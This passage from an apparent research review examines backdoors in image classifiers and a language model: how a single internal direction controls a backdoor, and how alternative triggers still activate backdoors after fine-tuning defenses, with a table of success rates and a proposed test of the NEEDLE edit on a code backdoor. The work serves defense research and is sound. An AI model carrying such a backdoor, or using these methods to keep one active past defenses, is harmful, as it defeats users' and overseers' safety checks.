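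The version that changes all tokens adds a different vector at each position, so it does not use a single direction in the usual sense. For fixed triggers such as a small patch, it worked best in the earliest layers. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that these layers have not yet combined information from different parts of the image, so each part of the trigger has its own representation. A few layers later, the signal reaches the summary token, and a single vector there begins to control the output. This happens earlier for faint triggers spread over the whole image, probably because every image patch contains enough evidence on its own.

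A single direction can therefore appear after the network has combined many local features, just as the refusal direction may appear after the network has evaluated the request. But in all these models, the trigger alone determines whether the model outputs the attacker's class. The results show that adding and removing a direction can control a backdoor, but they don't show that this works when the backdoor has a second condition.

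### Other triggers for the same backdoor

If a network turns many inputs into one internal signal, an input other than the original trigger might produce the same signal. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) looked for such alternative triggers in convolutional image classifiers, an older type of network without attention. They estimated the backdoor direction from the features just before the final classification layer. For each clean image, they searched for small pixel changes that would make the model predict the attacker's class and move the image's features along that direction.

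They first checked the direction by moving the features of clean images along it. In one model, moving them 60% of the way to the triggered features raised the average probability of the attacker's class from about 7% to about 90%, and moving them the full distance raised it to nearly 100%.

The alternative triggers still worked after defenses had disabled the original one. The table gives success rates, in percent, for a small network on a dataset with ten classes. Each range covers four kinds of attack.

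| Defense | Original trigger | Alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with disturbed neurons | 9–21 | 74–87 |
| Fine-tuning to match a clean model | 8–10 | 63–85 |

Abad and colleagues conclude that these defenses break the link between one trigger and the backdoor but leave the backdoor in place. However, small optimized changes can push even an image classifier without a backdoor into almost any chosen class, so a search that aims for the attacker's class may find a general weakness of the network instead of the backdoor. Alignment with the backdoor direction only partly addresses this concern. That direction points strongly toward the attacker's class in the final layer, so other ways of reaching that class may also align with it. Running the same search on clean models would show how much of the success comes from the backdoor.

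The defenses in this study fine-tune the network and don't remove a direction, so the results do not show that alternative triggers would still work after NEEDLE is applied. Abad and colleagues recommend that defenses target the backdoor's direction in the network's internal representations.

Alternative triggers could also help identify what NEEDLE removed from the code backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete triggers, and sometimes phrases with a similar meaning, can activate a language model's backdoor. An experimenter could collect such triggers for the code backdoor before the edit and retry them on coding requests afterward. If the edit removed the gate's output, all of them should fail. If it mainly removed the representation of "BadMagic", a trigger that the model represents differently might still activate the backdoor.
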